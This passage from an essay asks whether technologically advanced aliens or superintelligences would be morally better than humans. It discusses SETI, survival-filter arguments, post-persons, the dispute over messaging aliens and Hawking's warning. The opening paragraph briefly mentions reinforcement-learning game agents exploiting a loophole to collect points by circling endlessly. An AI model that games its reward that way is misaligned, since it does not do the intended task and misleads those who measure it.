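Existing AI systems provide some evidence that goals and ability can vary separately. Engineers train many of them by reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a numerical reward for certain results and gets better at obtaining it. Dung points out that engineers can train a program to excel at obtaining almost any reward, however pointless. Some programs that play video games, for example, have found loopholes that let them collect points endlessly by moving in circles, which they do very competently. But excelling at one game requires far less than general intelligence. Dung leaves open whether every reward could produce an agent that handles a wide range of difficult tasks in the real world, and whether his point applies to systems trained in other ways.

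The philosopher Peter Railton suspects that moral sensitivity may be hard to separate from intelligence in a more general intelligence. Dung reports that Railton thinks learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other, and that he cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If Railton is right, an amoral superintelligence would be possible but unusual. This may be the best reason to expect clever aliens to have some moral sensitivity. It is a weaker reason to expect them to extend it to us, because a species can be considerate towards its own members and still treat outsiders badly, as Swift's horses treated the Yahoos.

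### More capable, more varied

In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) asks how a conscious superintelligence might judge humans. He imagines alien ships arriving in 2040 after intercepting all our broadcasts, then proposes principles that beings more sentient than humans might follow and rates his confidence in each. He has low confidence that they would be more moral than us, partly because power corrupts. He has high confidence that their morals would vary more than ours, so that the best of them would be better than we can imagine and the worst more malicious. His ratings are subjective, and he says he has no empirical evidence for the principles. Still, the idea that greater capacities might widen the range of characters without improving the average is at least coherent.

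Van Belle is also confident that superior beings would treat inferior ones well in the hope that their own superiors would do the same for them. This might give even selfish aliens a reason to be kind to us, but only if they thought someone more powerful was likely to turn up and care how they had behaved.

### If the moral truth did move them

If clever beings do discover the moral truth and act on it, whether this is good for humans depends on what the truth is. Müller and Cannon mention some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't endorse that conclusion. Häggström recalls a passage in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) that considers what would happen if hedonistic utilitarianism were true. According to this theory, we should bring about as much pleasure, minus pain, as possible. Human brains are an inefficient way to produce pleasure. A powerful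 being that knew the theory was true and always acted on it would therefore turn us, and everything else in reach, into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per kilogram and second.

Like Williams's alien managers, this being would be better than us if the theory is true, but it would not be kind to us. Bostrom proposes a compromise for people who can choose a superintelligence's values. They could let it turn almost all of the accessible universe into hedonium and keep the Milky Way for humans and other animals. That would still leave a hundred billion galaxies for pleasure. Most humans would probably think this more than fair, but a strict hedonistic utilitarian would have to object, because the Milky Way would contain more pleasure if it were turned into hedonium too.

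## The case that old civilisations must be morally better

Bostrom's thesis is about intelligence, but many people who expect aliens to be good base this on the age of alien civilisations. They think a civilisation can't last a million years unless its members learn to control themselves. This idea has long appealed to scientists in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), which mostly involves listening for radio signals from other stars.

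These scientists have good reason to think that anyone they hear from will be older than us. Humans have had radio for little more than a century, so a civilisation at an earlier stage would have no transmitter. One at a later stage could be ahead of us by any length of time. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, argue similarly that aliens who could contact us would almost certainly have better technology, so the outcome would depend mainly on what they wanted.

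### What the searchers hoped for

In 1961 the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner suggested that the chance to learn from older civilisations might be the best reason to look for them. Frank Drake, who carried out the first modern search for alien radio signals in 1960, is quoted by the theologian Ted Peters in *Cutting the Ethical Pie for Engaging ETI* as saying that what we learned from other civilisations could help us to conserve resources, reduce poverty, find cheap energy and improve medicine. The two Voyager probes that NASA launched in 1977 each carried a recorded greeting from Kurt Waldheim, the Secretary-General of the United Nations. *Putting Our Best Signal Forward* (David, 1980) quotes his hope "to teach if we are called upon, to be taught if we are fortunate".

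Baum and colleagues mention that aliens might even use their first message to explain how we can avoid destroying ourselves with our technology. But they expect alien advice to be more useful in physics than in social matters, because physics is probably the same everywhere. A species that has never owned property, for example, may have little useful advice about poverty.

Carl Sagan is more restrained than Drake in his novel *Contact* (1985). An astronomer, Ellie Arroway, receives instructions for building a machine that carries her across the galaxy, where she meets an alien who has taken the form of her dead father. He is gentle with her but gives her no cures to take home. He tells her that aggressive civilisations nearly always destroy themselves and that his people let them.

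Drake also suggested a selfish reason for aliens to help us. Immortal beings would have an endless future to lose, so they would worry a great deal about wars and accidents. They might tell younger civilisations how to become immortal to make them equally cautious. We would benefit from this, but it wouldn't show that the immortals were morally better than us.

### Why aggressive civilisations might be gone

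Sagan and the astronomer William Newman put the alien's remark about aggression into an argument in 1983. They were answering the physicist Frank Tipler, who thought that any advanced civilisation would have spread across the galaxy by now, and that we are therefore probably alone. Part of their reply goes roughly as follows:

1. A technological civilisation sooner or later acquires weapons that could destroy it.
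2. If its members go on settling disputes by force, they will eventually use those weapons.
3. They will do so long before they could colonise much of the galaxy.
4. So the civilisations that last long enough to meet others will be those that gave up aggression, and they will treat others with respect.

Sagan had become gloomier about technology by the time of *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). In 1975 he and Drake had written in Scientific American's *The Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* that intelligence and technology have a high survival value. He now thought that intelligence had this value only "up to a point". In a passage on the quotations page *fermi paradox*, he describes civilisations that discover science, gain enormous power almost at once, and enter a "time of perils". Some set limits on what anyone may do, and survive, while others are "not so lucky or so prudent". The survivors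 need not be morally better, because luck is not a virtue and a prudent being may care only about itself.

In *Counting on Beauty*, Lemarchand (2008) argues that a long-lived civilisation cannot combine superior science with inferior morals, because the combination is "dynamically unstable" and guarantees self-destruction, perhaps within 100,000 to a million years. He then asks whether individuals who have learned to live peacefully with one another might also extend their benevolence to other planets.

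That question introduces a separate premise, which Sagan and Newman also need for their conclusion. Weapons may force a civilisation's members to get along with one another, but not obviously to care about anyone else. Lemarchand's benevolent aliens would also disappoint Drake, because they would tell young civilisations very little about science for fear that they would use it to kill themselves.

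### Peters on the myth of rescue

Peters thinks that hopes like Drake's are a myth, by which he means a cultural frame through which people see the world. At the core of this myth is the belief that science will save us, and that if human science can't rescue us from war and environmental ruin, the science of some older species will. He points out that researchers rank imaginary aliens by intelligence, though they could have ranked them by altruistic love. He also quotes Sagan's admission that his belief in far more advanced beings was only a plausible guess, not a scientific demonstration.

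People outside science hold this belief too. Paul Gilster, who runs the website Centauri Dreams, discusses it with the science writer Keith Cooper in the site's *SETI and Altruism* (2020). For years Gilster asked audiences at his public talks what they expected of intelligent aliens. A large majority assumed that an advanced civilisation would be far better than ours, and many looked forward to something like a second Renaissance. When he asked why they watched films about alien invasions, they said the films were fun. People who attend talks about space may be unusually hopeful about it, but his experience suggests that the attitude Peters describes is common.

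Peters asks how evolution, which he describes as a struggle for existence, could produce saviours. This is a fair question to put to Drake, who gives no reason in the quoted passage for expecting aliens to be generous. Sagan and Newman have an answer, because they describe how aggression might eliminate itself. Peters is also too quick to say that natural selection should lead us to expect hostility. It produced predators, but it also produced animals that nurse their young and bees that work themselves to death for their sisters.

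The belief's resemblance to a religious hope doesn't matter very much either. Shipwrecked sailors have strong emotional reasons to believe that a ship is coming, and sometimes one is. Peters is right that wishing for something is no evidence for it, so the belief has to be judged on other evidence.

### Altruism, niceness and peace at home

Cooper complains that people who predict altruistic aliens, usually astrophysicists working outside their own field, often confuse altruism with being nice. Biologists call an act altruistic if it benefits someone else but leaves the one who does it worse off. A driver who misses a job interview to change a stranded stranger's tyre is altruistic, while one who only smiles at the stranger is just being nice. Aliens could be pleasant and still be unwilling to make sacrifices for us.

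Cooper considers two ways altruism can evolve: through helping relatives and through exchanging favours. Humans and aliens are presumably unrelated, so by Hamilton's rule no benefit to us could outweigh any cost to them. Aliens living 500 light years away would also have to wait at least a thousand years for us to return a favour, and might never get anything back. Cooper concludes that we shouldn't count on altruism from aliens.

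Aliens could still be altruistic. People donate to help strangers on other continents and to protect whales, which are only distantly related to us and don't help us in return. Natural selection may have given us sympathy because it helped our ancestors look after their families, but we feel it for others too. Aliens' sympathy might also extend beyond their families. Cooper argues that anyone who expects them to be altruistic needs more evidence than their survival.

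Cooper grants that a civilisation may have given up war in order to survive, but he can think of unpleasant ways to do it. Its members might get on well with one another and hate everyone else. Or a dictatorship like the one in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* might keep the peace by denying everyone freedom. Such a dictatorship becomes a more serious possibility as weapons become easier to make. If any one of a billion individuals could destroy the planet, their rulers might see no alternative to watching everyone constantly. The civilisation could then survive for a million years in a state that most humans would hate to live in.

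Aliens may leave other species alone out of self-interest rather than goodness. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013) argues that a civilisation able to travel between the stars must already recycle nearly everything it needs, because its crews spend so long aboard ship. It would have little use for our planet and no reason to risk making an enemy. It might also gain more by trading with us than by robbing us. Both sides can benefit from trade even when one is better at everything, as a surgeon who types quickly still gains by paying someone else to type her letters. *Too Damned Quiet?* (2011) is less hopeful, since all living things have presumably evolved to compete for resources, but it allows that enlightened self-interest may eventually prevail.

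Prudent aliens and good aliens would both leave us alone as long as attacking us wasn't in their interest. We would see a difference only if we had something the prudent ones wanted and could take without risk.

### Post-persons in nature

The astronomer Milan Ćirković and the philosopher Ana Katić published the fullest defence of the hopeful view in 2022. They start from a debate about whether we should use drugs, genetic changes or other technology to make people morally better, which is known as moral enhancement. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu think humans need it because our weapons have advanced faster than our morals. The bioethicist Vojin Rakić has argued that we must create beings with a higher moral standing than ours, while Nicholas Agar has argued that we must not.

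Ćirković and Katić suggest that we might be able to find such beings instead. People found rubber and diamonds in nature long before anyone knew how to make them, and morally superior beings may already have evolved on another planet. They divide all the inhabitants of the universe into three classes:

| Class | Moral reasoning | Acting on it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-persons | None | – |
| Mere persons, such as humans | Yes | Sometimes fail |
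| Post-persons | Yes | Always |

A post-person, on this definition, is a being that can reason about morality and always acts on its conclusions. Ćirković and Katić also call its reasoning advanced and, in one place, "unmistakable", but they leave open whether post-persons have more moral knowledge than we do. They describe post-persons as superior in moral status, although their definition covers only how post-persons think and behave.

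### From moral education to radio telescopes

Ćirković and Katić then argue that we should support SETI in order to find post-persons:

1. It is morally laudable to seek moral education.
2. If post-persons are possible, they could give us moral education by communicating with us.
3. At least some post-persons are extraterrestrial.
4. SETI is the way to communicate with extraterrestrial post-persons.
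5. So it is morally laudable to support SETI.

Few people would dispute the premise that moral education is worth seeking. Ćirković and Katić trace it to Socrates and note that even opponents of moral enhancement accept it.

They treat the premise that post-persons could educate us as practically true by definition. But their definition requires only that post-persons reason about morality, perhaps in an advanced way, and act consistently, and neither makes someone a good teacher. A woman who has never wanted a drink may not know how to help an alcoholic, and post-persons who had never felt torn between duty and desire might not know how to help us. If their moral knowledge were no greater than ours, they might also have nothing new to tell us. Even if they could teach us well, they might not want to.

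The premise that some post-persons are extraterrestrial rests on an argument by elimination. Ćirković and Katić say that if it were false, post-persons would have to be impossible or able to arise only on Earth. They reject the first option because they think even critics of enhancement grant that post-persons are possible, and the second because they think Earth is most unlikely to be unique. They overlook that post-persons might be able to arise on many planets without having done so yet on any, in which case there would be none for us to learn from. Post-persons might also exist only so far away that their signals will never reach us.

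SETI is the way to communicate with old civilisations if we rule out revelation, as Ćirković and Katić do. This may hardly count as communication, since we would wait at least 600 years for an answer from a teacher 300 light years away. But people learn a good deal from books by authors who died long ago, and they might learn from a long message in the same way.

Even if we accept all four premises, the conclusion is modest, because it is laudable to look for moral education in many places, such as libraries. How much we should spend on looking for it with radio telescopes depends on how likely it is that good teachers are transmitting. Ćirković and Katić recognise this and go on to argue that the probability is significant.

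### Two billion years older

Ćirković and Katić begin by noting that our galaxy probably contains billions of roughly Earth-like planets, most of them older than Earth. The median planet is about two billion years older. They also rely on the Copernican principle, that we should not assume our own planet is special without evidence. So evolution has probably gone much further in some places than it has here. They think that greater age is likely to bring greater wisdom, including ethical wisdom, other things being equal. They admit that this may sound like old-fashioned respect for elders, but say that they mean it only as a matter of probability.

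A planet's age, however, is weak evidence of its civilisation's age. A planet two billion years older than ours might have only microbes, as Earth did for most of its history, or might have lost its last intelligent inhabitants a billion years ago. Nor is a long ancestry enough to make a species morally wise, since that of horseshoe crabs goes back more than 400 million years. A long history gives inhabitants more opportunities to become wise, but something has to lead them to use those opportunities.

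Ćirković and Katić think danger selects for morally better civilisations. Like Sagan and Newman, they expect civilisations to destroy themselves unless they control their aggression. They add Persson and Savulescu's claim that moral enhancement is the best protection against such disasters. If that is true, enhanced civilisations are more likely to survive, whether they enhanced themselves deliberately or became better by accident. Over enough time, the share of unenhanced civilisations should fall towards zero, just as badly adapted animals disappear. Any aliens we hear from would then probably be post-persons.

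### The survival filter in numbers

This argument treats danger as a filter that removes civilisations with certain traits. We can apply this filter to made-up numbers to see what it would do.

Suppose 300 civilisations acquire weapons that could destroy them. A hundred are benevolent towards other species. Another hundred are peaceful at home but indifferent to other species. The remaining hundred are aggressive towards everybody. Half of the benevolent civilisations and half of the indifferent ones survive, but only 5 per cent of the aggressive ones do.

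| Civilisations | At the start | Chance of survival | Survivors | Share of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | 100 | 50% | 50 | 48% |
| Outwardly indifferent | 100 | 50% | 50 | 48% |
| Aggressive | 100 | 5% | 5 | 5% |

The filter does what Sagan and Newman say. Aggressive civilisations fall from a third of the total to about a twentieth. Benevolent civilisations rise from a third to nearly half, but so do indifferent ones, so a survivor is no more likely to be benevolent than indifferent. The general rule is

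benevolent survivors / indifferent survivors = (*B* / *I*) × (*s*<sub>B</sub> / *s*<sub>I</sub>),

where *B* and *I* are the numbers at the start and *s*<sub>B</sub> and *s*<sub>I</sub> are the chances of survival. When the two chances are equal, the filter leaves the ratio exactly as it was. Repeating the filter doesn't help. After a second round with the same chances, aggressive civilisations would make up only about half of one per cent of survivors, and the other two groups would still be level.

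The starting numbers therefore matter a great deal. If 10 out of 1,000 civilisations are benevolent at the start, 490 are indifferent and 500 are aggressive, then 5 benevolent, 245 indifferent and 25 aggressive civilisations survive, and fewer than 2 per cent of the survivors are benevolent.

The outlook is worse if we include Cooper's peaceful xenophobes, civilisations whose members are kind to one another and hostile to every other species. Suppose we add a hundred of them to the original 300. Because they are peaceful at home, half of them survive too. The survivors are now 50 benevolent civilisations, 50 indifferent ones, 50 xenophobic ones and 5 that are aggressive towards everybody, so more than a third would be hostile to us.

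### What would favour benevolence

A defender of the hopeful view needs an extra premise, and there are at least two that would work.

One is that benevolence helps a civilisation to survive. If only 25 of the hundred indifferent civilisations in the table survived, instead of 50, benevolent civilisations would make up 63 per cent of the survivors. Even a small advantage would add up if dangers recurred. If benevolent civilisations survive each danger half the time and indifferent ones 45 per cent of the time, then after ten dangers the benevolent survivors outnumber the indifferent ones by almost three to one. But only about one benevolent civilisation in a thousand would survive all ten. Repeated dangers of this kind would therefore give us more reason to trust any survivors, but they would also make it less likely that any live nearby.

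It isn't obvious why caring about other species would keep a civilisation from destroying itself with its own weapons. One possible reason is that people who ignore the suffering of outsiders may also ignore that of minorities or future generations, which could lead to war or ruin at home. This seems plausible for humans, but another species might care about all its own members and still ignore the suffering of other species.

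The other premise, which Lemarchand suggests, is that peace at home leads to kindness abroad. If 20 of the 50 indifferent survivors in the table gradually come to care about other planets, two thirds of all survivors end up benevolent. The philosopher Peter Singer has described moral progress on Earth as an expanding circle, in which people gradually extend moral concern to those they once excluded, such as slaves and, more recently, animals. This is some evidence for Lemarchand's premise, but it comes from one species, and most people who worry about animals still eat them. Swift's horses live at peace with one another but never come to care about the Yahoos.

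The filter might also remove wasteful civilisations. An article from NASA (2017) discusses the possibility that intelligent beings tend to expand unsustainably and unintentionally destroy themselves. If so, the survivors are those that used resources sustainably. Baum and colleagues think that such civilisations would be less likely to destroy us, because they wouldn't need our resources. But they also distinguish conservationists, who protect an ecosystem because they depend on it, from preservationists, who protect it for its own sake. A forest may last equally well under either, so this filter wouldn't favour preservationists.

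Nobody knows the real survival rates. We know of one technological civilisation, our own, and it has had nuclear weapons only since 1945. Since then, the great powers have avoided nuclear war partly by threatening to destroy one another. If civilisations usually survive this way, old ones may be especially good at making threats.

### If human values are unique, and if they aren't

Ćirković and Katić also give a supporting argument that doesn't depend on survival rates. They say that either human values exist nowhere else in the universe, or other beings can arrive at them too.

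If our values are unique, they will vanish with us, so protecting humanity becomes one of the most important ethical tasks. We then need to know about anything in space that threatens us, from asteroids and exploding stars to hostile aliens. We also need to estimate how much of the universe's energy our descendants could use to create things of value before rivals take it.

If our values are not unique, we could learn from other beings who may have realised them better than we have. We might even decide that different values were superior and adopt them. Ćirković and Katić compare this to a religious conversion, which they say must be entirely free and sincere. They conclude that we should search in either case.

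Human values might be partly shared and partly unique. Many alien species might love their children as we do, for example, while only humans care about music. This hardly damages the argument, since we would then have both reasons to search for aliens. A bigger difficulty is that the two reasons support very different kinds of search. If our values are unique, we are looking out for dangers and competitors. We might be looking for teachers only if our values are shared, and even then the aliens might live up to them no better than we do. So the dilemma gives us a reason to look for aliens but doesn't make them any more likely to be good.

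### Risk and opportunity

Katić later wrote a more cautious paper with Rakić, *Extraterrestrial and Other to Humans Unobservable and Incomprehensible Forms of Cognition* (Rakić and Katić, 2025). They consider the four combinations of higher or lower intelligence with better or worse morals. They think less intelligent beings would probably never reach us and could do us little harm if they did. Cleverer but morally worse beings would be an obvious danger, and we could do little to protect ourselves. Beings who were both cleverer and morally better, which they consider the most likely case, could be either a threat or an opportunity.

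They see an opportunity because, following Singer, they expect such beings to include us in their circle of moral concern, and a threat because the beings might sacrifice us if it served their interests. These expectations don't fit together well. If beings sacrificed us merely for their own benefit, we would have good reason to doubt that they were morally better than us. The threat makes more sense if they sacrificed us for some greater good, as Williams's alien managers might.

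It is also unclear why this should be the most likely case. Rakić and Katić argue that intelligence superior to ours almost certainly exists in a universe close to infinite, but cruel geniuses almost certainly exist in such a universe too. The same problem affects Ćirković and Katić's claim that morally superior beings will evolve somewhere if they are possible at all. A large enough universe can contain nearly everything, so we can't infer from its size which beings we are likely to meet.

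The most interesting of the four combinations may be beings that are less intelligent than us but morally better, which Rakić and Katić consider the least relevant. They say such beings could be better only by acting more reliably on what they believed. Humans often know what they ought to do and don't do it, a failing that Rakić calls the comprehension-motivation gap. Simple creatures without this gap might set us an example. This suggests a modest version of Ćirković and Katić's hope, in which even post-persons who know no more about morality than we do might show us how to keep our promises, answer our letters and give away the money we already think we should give.

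### Consistency in a bad cause

Post-persons always act on their moral reasoning, but that is a virtue only if the reasoning is good. The people of the cold moon, who stop eating once they can't work, always act on their moral reasoning, so they count as post-persons.

Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884) contains a human example. Huck is helping Jim escape from slavery, and his conscience troubles him because he grew up believing it is wrong to steal a slave from his owner. He decides to turn Jim in, finds that he can't, and concludes that he is weak and wicked. A post-person with Huck's beliefs and reasoning would have handed Jim over.

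A small calculation shows when consistency helps. Suppose a being faces a series of choices between two acts, one right and one wrong. It judges correctly with probability *p*. A mere person follows her judgement 70 per cent of the time and otherwise does the opposite, so she acts rightly with probability

0.7*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) = 0.3 + 0.4*p*.

If a post-person and a mere person each judge correctly with probability *p*, the post-person also acts rightly with probability *p*. It is more likely than the mere person to do so only if *p* is more than one half. If both judge correctly 90 per cent of the time, the post-person acts rightly 90 per cent of the time and the mere person 66 per cent. If both judge correctly only 20 per cent of the time, the figures are 20 and 38 per cent.

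Ćirković and Katić could answer that advanced moral reasoning would correct such mistakes. A being that always followed its reasoning would give up a bad rule as soon as it saw an argument against it, whereas humans often see the argument and carry on as before. This is an advantage, but it depends on where the reasoning starts. The people of the cold moon might drop their rule if somebody showed them a better way to share the food, but if they thought that only useful lives were worth living, more reasoning might only make them stricter. To exclude such people, Ćirković and Katić would have to require that post-persons are usually right about morality, which is the question they set aside.

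### How to recognise a better teacher

We would learn little from an old civilisation's moral advice if it agreed with what we already think. If it disagreed, it would look like a mistake, and we would have only our own moral beliefs to judge whether the senders were ahead of us or merely different.

In other subjects, people can often recognise superior expertise without understanding it. A beginner knows that a grandmaster is better at chess because the grandmaster wins, and patients can tell that a treatment works because they recover. Morality has no agreed result by which to judge who is better. A civilisation's long survival doesn't show that it is morally better, since indifferent and xenophobic civilisations may last just as long as benevolent ones.

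A better approach is to ask the aliens for their reasons. People can often follow an argument they could never have thought of, as students follow proofs that took mathematicians centuries to find. A slave owner in 1780 could understand being asked whether he would accept slavery for his own children. Aliens might similarly show us that some of our beliefs conflict, or that we have overlooked a consequence. This would work only if their argument started from something we accept, and they would have no such starting point if they wanted to replace our most basic values.

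We would also have to tell teaching from manipulation. A clever adult can talk a child into almost anything, and the child may sincerely believe he has learned something. Ćirković and Katić require a conversion to alien values to be free, but a skilfully manipulated person usually feels free too. If all humans adopted the aliens' opinion after a century of messages, this might show that the opinion was right or only that the aliens were persuasive.

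We might be bad at learning from morally better aliens in any case. Rakić and Katić suspect that most people may wrongly believe they act morally, and think such people are among the hardest to improve because they see nothing to correct. If they are right, many of us would dismiss a morally superior teacher. Others might worship an inferior one, as Gulliver did. The aliens could have the same weakness, since after a million years of obeying their own consciences perfectly, they might find it very hard to imagine that they were wrong.

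We would most like to know how old civilisations treat weaker beings that can't complain. A message is a poor source for this, because the senders choose what goes into it and might send what flatters them first. David reports that the physician and essayist Lewis Thomas wanted to introduce humanity to aliens by broadcasting all of Bach. Thomas admitted that this would be bragging, but added, "We can tell the harder truths later."

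Gilster imagines a second signal arriving a few days after the first: "Disregard that first message. The one you want to talk to is me". Cooper says he would be delighted. Even if nobody could translate either message, two competing beacons from one planet would suggest that its inhabitants disagree. If we could translate them, we might hear from the first senders' critics, who would have less reason to leave out servants, prisoners and neighbouring species.

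## Sending messages in the hope of help

Some people would rather send messages to aliens than listen and wait for them to get in touch. In Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* (2008), the Chinese astrophysicist Ye Wenjie uses a secret military base to contact a distant civilisation. She invites it to take over the Earth, hoping it will save humans from themselves.

### Ye Wenjie's inference

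Ye has reasons to despair of humanity. During the Cultural Revolution, she watches Red Guards beat to death her father, a physics professor who taught relativity. Her mother and sister have betrayed him. According to LitCharts' *Ye Wenjie Character Analysis*, she sends her first signal in 1971 and waits about eight years for a reply, which reads "Do not answer!! Do not answer!!!" The sender is an alien pacifist trying to protect the Earth, but Ye answers anyway.

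An interrogator later asks why she expected so much of the aliens. She reasons that beings who can travel between the stars must have very advanced science, and that a society with such science must have more advanced morals too. The interrogator asks whether that conclusion is scientific.

City Journal writes that Ye Wenjie had "zero evidence" that a civilization with more advanced science would also be morally better. She had some evidence, but it pointed the other way. By the 1970s humans knew far more science than in any earlier century, yet the novel describes their insanity as at its peak, with enough nuclear missiles to destroy the planet ten times over. A scientist who saw this on the only planet she could observe had no grounds for expecting more science to bring better morals on another. The alien's warning was also evidence, since it showed that at least one of the aliens was kind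 and that this one expected the others to behave badly.

The Trisolarans' planet has three suns, whose unpredictable movements repeatedly freeze and melt its surface. About 200 of their civilisations have already perished. They badly want a planet with a steady climate, so they send a thousand ships to take ours and get rid of us. Ye had overlooked that powerful beings can also have great needs. In a later chapter, summarised in LitCharts' *The Three-Body Problem*, she admits that we might be "mere bugs" to them.

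Real people reason much as Ye did. In an article from the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2016), a speaker named Mao says that aliens much more intelligent than us would not be so narrow-minded as to compete with us. Bulunews' *Scientists hope to broadcast DNA and Earth's location for curious aliens* reports that a scientist named Jiang and his colleagues think a species able to communicate across space may well have learned the value of peace and cooperation. Mao treats competition as stupid, but it is stupid only for beings who don't gain by it. Jiang's group relies on the survival filter, which may remove civilisations that fight among themselves without making the survivors kinder to outsiders.

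Liu himself is wary. In a documentary described in iiab.live's *Rendezvous with the Future*, he says, "Any child knows not to open the door to strangers". The psychologist Douglas Vakoch, who runs an organisation that sends messages to the stars, also appears in the documentary and would have answered as Ye did.

### The dispute over deliberate messages

In 1974 astronomers used the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico to send a message towards a distant star cluster. According to Centauri Dreams, Britain's Astronomer Royal, Martin Ryle, responded by asking the International Astronomical Union to denounce such messages. Over the next forty years or so, people sent about a dozen more, including some serious attempts at communication and an advertisement for Doritos.

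The novelist David Brin, in *SETI, METI and the paradox of extraterrestrial life*, objects that everyone else in the galaxy seems to be keeping quiet. Older and more powerful civilisations may know something that we don't, so he thinks anyone who wants to start shouting should first have to show that it is safe. (METI stands for messaging extraterrestrial intelligence, as opposed to searching for it.)

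Vakoch replied with what Brin called perhaps the first cogent argument for sending messages. Any civilisation we contact is likely to be much older than ours and to have met others before us, so it should be better at understanding our message than we would be at understanding one from it. If we write first, the two sides may understand each other sooner. Vakoch also suggests that aliens who already know about us might be waiting for a deliberate greeting, just as researchers might have a rule against disturbing animals that haven't approached them. He adds a moral reason. People like to imagine joining a galactic club, but nobody has offered to contribute to it, and sending a message would give the aliens something.

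Brin called this "baloney". He argued that if old civilisations wanted to talk, they could save even more time by broadcasting simple lessons for beginners, which would take very little effort. He has also addressed any hidden watchers on the radio and in an open letter on the internet, but has had no response.

The two also disagree about whether a message adds to the danger. Vakoch argues that any aliens able to travel here would already have detected us. If radio telescopes keep improving for three more centuries at the rate they have since the 1930s, even we could pick up stray television signals from 500 light years away. Brin asks why anyone is so eager to send a message if the aliens already know about us. Vakoch can fairly reply that the purpose is to tell them we want to talk, which our television programmes don't tell them. But then the message is meant to change what the aliens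 do, and whether we should welcome that change depends on what they are like.

The economist Robin Hanson, who sides with Brin, was disturbed that many people in this field consider aliens overwhelmingly friendly. He suspects that modern societies have taught these people to see greed, revenge and war as marks of backward cultures, so they expect very advanced cultures to have outgrown them. Soviet researchers similarly expected aliens to be socialists. Hanson thinks they are wrong to treat aggression as a single quantity that falls with progress. In his view, people have learned to start fewer pointless fights, but also to take advantage more quickly of those who can't fight back. He mentions academics who are cordial to their equals but write unfair reviews of papers by rivals who can't retaliate.

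The anthropologist Jerome Barkow imagines a species whose ancestors competed with a second intelligent species instead of with one another. Its members might cooperate well among themselves but automatically hate every other intelligent being, and they might search the sky for enemies. Barkow advises keeping quiet or, if we must send something, sending abstract art, which would reveal very little about us. Vakoch wants roughly the opposite from a message.

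The Russian astronomer Alexander Zaitsev, who has sent several messages, takes the silence as a sign that aliens are too timid to speak, and thinks we should coax them. Brin finds it odd to expect beings who are both altruistic and paranoid while being vastly more powerful than us. He allows that humans, as descendants of sociable apes, may be unusually outgoing.

### Who may answer for the Earth

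Ye decides for everyone. Since the 1990s, guidelines from the International Academy of Astronautics have asked astronomers who detect a signal not to reply before international consultation. Whether anyone should consult before sending an unprompted message is more contentious. Vakoch reports that the academy's SETI committee voted three times against calling for such consultation. Brin says that earlier committees had supported it for more than ten years, until enthusiasts packed the meetings, and he resigned from his posts in protest. In 2015 he, Elon Musk and others signed a statement saying that a worldwide discussion should come before any message is sent. Such guidelines and statements are voluntary, so they restrain only people willing to follow them.

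Hanson points out that if each group may decide for itself, the most optimistic group decides for all. Suppose that sending a message would be a mistake, and that 50 groups have suitable transmitters. Each judges the matter independently and has a 95 per cent chance of getting it right. The chance that at least one of them sends the message is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92.

Careful people could therefore be almost certain to make the mistake between them.

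Seth Shostak of the SETI Institute fears that a worldwide discussion about sending messages would end in a permanent ban, because nobody could rule out a disaster. Brin answers that geneticists once suspended some experiments to study the risks, agreed on safety rules and went back to work. This is encouraging, but geneticists could learn about the risks by studying microbes, and we have no aliens to study.

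Hanson also tries to estimate how much risk we should accept, starting from signals that astronomers send by accident. The Arecibo telescope, which collapsed in 2020, also worked as a radar for studying asteroids, and its beam was far more noticeable to aliens than ordinary television. The telescope cost about $10 million a year to run and spent 2 per cent of its time transmitting, so transmitting cost about $200,000 a year, or roughly two billionths of the world's income at the time. Hanson takes this as a crude guide to what the transmissions were worth. By that measure, continuing them would be a bad bargain if it raised the chance that aliens destroy us by even one in a billion.

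The estimate is rough, and Hanson accepts that a good chance of enormous gifts from friendly aliens would change it. Still, it suggests how much confidence Ye needed, because even someone who is 99.9 per cent sure that whoever hears us will be kind leaves a one in a thousand chance that they won't be.

### Hawking and Columbus

In 2010 the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that a visit from aliens might go as badly for us as Columbus's arrival did for Native Americans. The geographer Jared Diamond, whom Baum and colleagues quote, made a similar comparison and included chimpanzees and gorillas among the victims. Humans who discovered other intelligent beings have killed, infected and enslaved them, and kept their skulls for medical research.

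This history is a good reply to Ye, because the Spaniards had better ships and weapons than the people they met but did not treat them any better as a result. It is a poorer guide to what aliens would do. Columbus reached the Caribbean in about five weeks and was looking for gold. He met people with bodies and needs like his own, whom his successors could put to work in mines. Visitors from another star would probably have machines to do their work and some way to make their food, but they might want us for something else. In a 1960s book that Baum and colleagues cite, Carl Sagan and the astronomer Iosif Shklovskii suggest that humans may have some rare talent without knowing it, just as a sea lion doesn't know that people keep it captive because it can balance a ball on its nose.

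Smallpox and other diseases caused much of the death in the Americas after Europeans arrived, and even the friendliest visitor could have carried them. Alien germs might be harmless to us, since they would have evolved in very different bodies, but they might attack our crops. Good visitors would want to take precautions, but they might not know which ones to take.

The journalist Robert Wright replied to Hawking that human moral concern has widened since Columbus's day. Brazil's government, for example, now tries to leave isolated peoples in the Amazon alone. In *What intelligent alien life can tell us about morality*, a 2010 Practical Ethics post, the philosopher Guy Kahane argues that anyone who expects very advanced aliens to behave like conquistadors should also expect us to be no better in 500 years, even if we learn to alter our own aggressive motives.

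This is a fair reply to anyone who treats 1492 as typical. But Wright argues in *Nonzero* (2000) that moral progress happens because trade and technology give more and more people something to gain from one another. Aliens a million years ahead of us might have nothing to gain from us. Humans have also treated other species worse than they have treated one another, and we would be another species to the aliens. Kahane thinks it mildly plausible that technical and moral progress are weakly linked, though perhaps too weakly to justify sending messages. He adds that Hawking knew nothing relevant that the more hopeful Sagan hadn't known, and that their different expectations reflect the mood of their times.

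### The good may stay at home

Kahane describes three other possibilities, any of which could turn out badly for us. One is that scientific progress often does lead to moral progress, but morally better beings lose interest in exploring space. The aliens who turn up would then be the exceptions, who came only because their moral development had gone badly wrong.

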